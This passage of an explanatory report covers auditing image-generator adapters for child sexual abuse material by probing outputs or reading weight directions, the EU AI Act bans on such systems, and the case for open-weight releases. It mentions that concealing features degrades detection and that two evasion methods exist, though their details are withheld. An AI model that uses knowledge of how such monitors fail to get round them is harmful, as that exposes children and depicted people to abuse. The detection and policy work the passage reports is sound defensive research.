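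Even the lower rate could create a lot of work. Suppose a site receives 100,000 adapters, 100 of which specialise in CSAM. A detector that caught all 100 and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise about 1,100 alarms, only 9% of them correct. At a false-positive rate of 4.21%, about 2% would be correct. Staff couldn't check a doubtful case by generating a picture, so they would have to rely on the description, the uploader's other files or an organisation with legal authority to investigate.

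The method detects only direct specialisation, where someone trained the adapter on the prohibited content. It isn't designed to find abilities that appear only when a user combines several models, and the researchers haven't shown that it works on base models. The CSAM adapters came from organisations that already knew about them, so new ones may be harder to recognise.

### Reading the adapter's weights alone

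An even simpler audit would examine the adapter without running the model. Early classifiers of this kind could succeed by measuring the size of the weight changes, because adult adapters on CivitAI tended to change the weights more than harmless ones did. When Suriyakumar and colleagues removed the differences in size, the AUC of a classifier on the weights fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while the AUC of Gaussian probing rose slightly, from 0.924 to 0.943.

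Africa and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, avoid the problem by measuring the direction of the change. In their simplified account, an adapter that teaches one subject changes a layer by

B · A = γ · u · aᵀ

Here a is the cue that activates the change, u is the direction the change adds to the layer's output, and γ is its strength. Singular value decomposition recovers u whatever the value of γ. The researchers join the directions from several layers into one list and train a classifier on it.

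They used apparent age as a lawful stand-in, training 300 adapters on synthetic faces of children, youths or adults. The classifier distinguished the groups with an AUC of 0.993, compared with 0.967 for Gaussian probing. On a broader set of 957 adapters covering seven kinds of subject, Gaussian probing did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.986 compared with 0.976 for the classifier. Combining the two methods raised the AUC to between 0.993 and 0.995, so each uses some information that the other lacks.

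The age classifier also correctly made no confident prediction for any of 627 adapters for unrelated subjects such as birds and textures. When the researchers built adapters with the learned age information concealed, the overall AUC dropped to 0.83, though it was still 0.96 for recognising children.

This approach needs no graphics processor and creates no unfinished latents, which is useful because their legal status is uncertain. But Africa and colleagues never tested it on a CSAM adapter, and recognising that an adapter generates images of children is very different from recognising that it generates images of their abuse. They also found two moderately effective ways to evade the detector and withheld the details.

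Either audit helps only where someone chooses to run it. A hosting site could screen uploads, a company could screen adapters before running them for customers, and police could examine files on a seized computer. Adapters that people exchange privately would go unscreened until police seized a computer containing them.

### What the European ban asks of someone who releases weights

The EU's new ban on systems that generate CSAM is Article 5(1)(bb) of the AI Act, and Article 5(1)(ba) is the matching ban for non-consensual intimate material. Both cover placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added both bans, applies them to a provider in two cases:

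- The provider intends the system to produce such material.
- The material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome "without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems, but not those that fall under Article 5's ban (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A developer might argue that a file of weights alone is a model and not yet a system, because the Act treats models as components of systems. That argument is weaker if the developer also publishes software that turns prompts into images. The regulation's recitals (its introductory notes) mention open-source releases, so the legislators evidently expected the ban to cover some of them.

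Much then depends on what counts as a significant modification. If the release counts as a system, a plausible reading is:

| What someone releases | Does the ban apply to them? |
|---|---|
| A model made to produce CSAM or undress real people without consent | Yes |
| A general generator that readily makes such pictures and has no safeguards | Probably |
| A generator whose only safeguard is a filter that users can easily switch off | Probably |
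| A generator with filtered training data that needs substantial retraining to make such pictures | Probably not |

Ready-made adapters are a harder case because adding one changes how the model works but can take less skill than training a model. The text is unclear on whether the adapter maker's effort counts or only the user's. Guidelines from the European Commission may clarify this. The Commission is consulting on a draft until 8 January 2027, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

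The recitals list possible safeguards, including data cleaning, refusal training, prompt guardrails, content filters and abuse detection. Data cleaning and refusal training affect the weights themselves, so their effects are present in any downloaded copy. The others need an operator to keep them running. An internal monitor could therefore help a hosted service comply, but it would add little to a release of the weights if users could leave it out.

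Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report. Under the recitals, corrective measures should be reasonable for the system and the way the provider released it. A developer can publish a safer version and ask hosts to withdraw the old one, but can't change the copies people already have.

The ban on use applies to people who use a system to make prohibited material, but the AI Act doesn't impose its duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Someone making CSAM at home would therefore mainly face criminal law. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by the international hotline network INHOPE, reports a provisional EU agreement to update that law to cover systems designed or adapted to produce CSAM. The new rules still need formal adoption.

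The European approach is broader than Britain's new offence, which covers image generators made with intent to produce CSAM. Texas also has a law based on intent. Minnesota prohibits services from letting users nudify an identifiable person, whatever the service's stated purpose, unless doing so requires substantial technical skill from the user.

The British and US rules on data that can be converted into an image also raise the question of whether a model could itself count as an illegal image. Mai and colleagues point out that "conversion" fits a compressed file, which always produces the same picture, much better than a model, which can produce countless different ones.

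### Should developers release the weights?

The research on internal monitors is a good argument for releasing model weights openly. Outside researchers could build and compare IGD, CSTI and FlowGuard because they could read the activations or latents of downloadable models. A company that keeps its weights private can publish its safety results, but others can't check them in the same way.

Open models also have many lawful uses. Artists and small businesses can adapt them cheaply, and hospitals can process private pictures without sending them to another company. People whose legitimate work involves nudity or wounds can avoid the false alarms of hosted services. Older models will remain available whatever developers do next, so withholding a new one prevents only the additional harm its better abilities would cause.

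That additional harm could still be large. A new model may produce more convincing pictures, make longer videos or need fewer photographs to imitate a person. Once people have copied the weights, the developer can't take them back, even if a serious problem appears. The victims have no say in the decision to release them. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 46 women and four men to deepfake pornography. Only eight of the 50 had manipulated images still online. For many of the others, the sites had a page advertising a nudification tool, or old search records. Shultz and colleagues want the EU rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models as well as nudification apps.

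Kale and colleagues argue that policy and technical work have to go together, in reply to some people who would rather rely on criminal law, education and support for victims than on technical safeguards. Laws can deter the people who run nudification sites or trade abusive adapters, but police will rarely know what someone generates in private.

The case for release is strongest when a model can't easily produce realistic sexual pictures of people, even after modest fine-tuning. Developers can test this lawfully before release by using stand-in concepts, as researchers have done with glasses and apparent age. They would learn little about what users will be able to make if they tested only the original model with its filters on. If a small adapter restores the prohibited ability, a developer can keep the weights private and offer the model as a hosted service, where monitors and filters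 still work.
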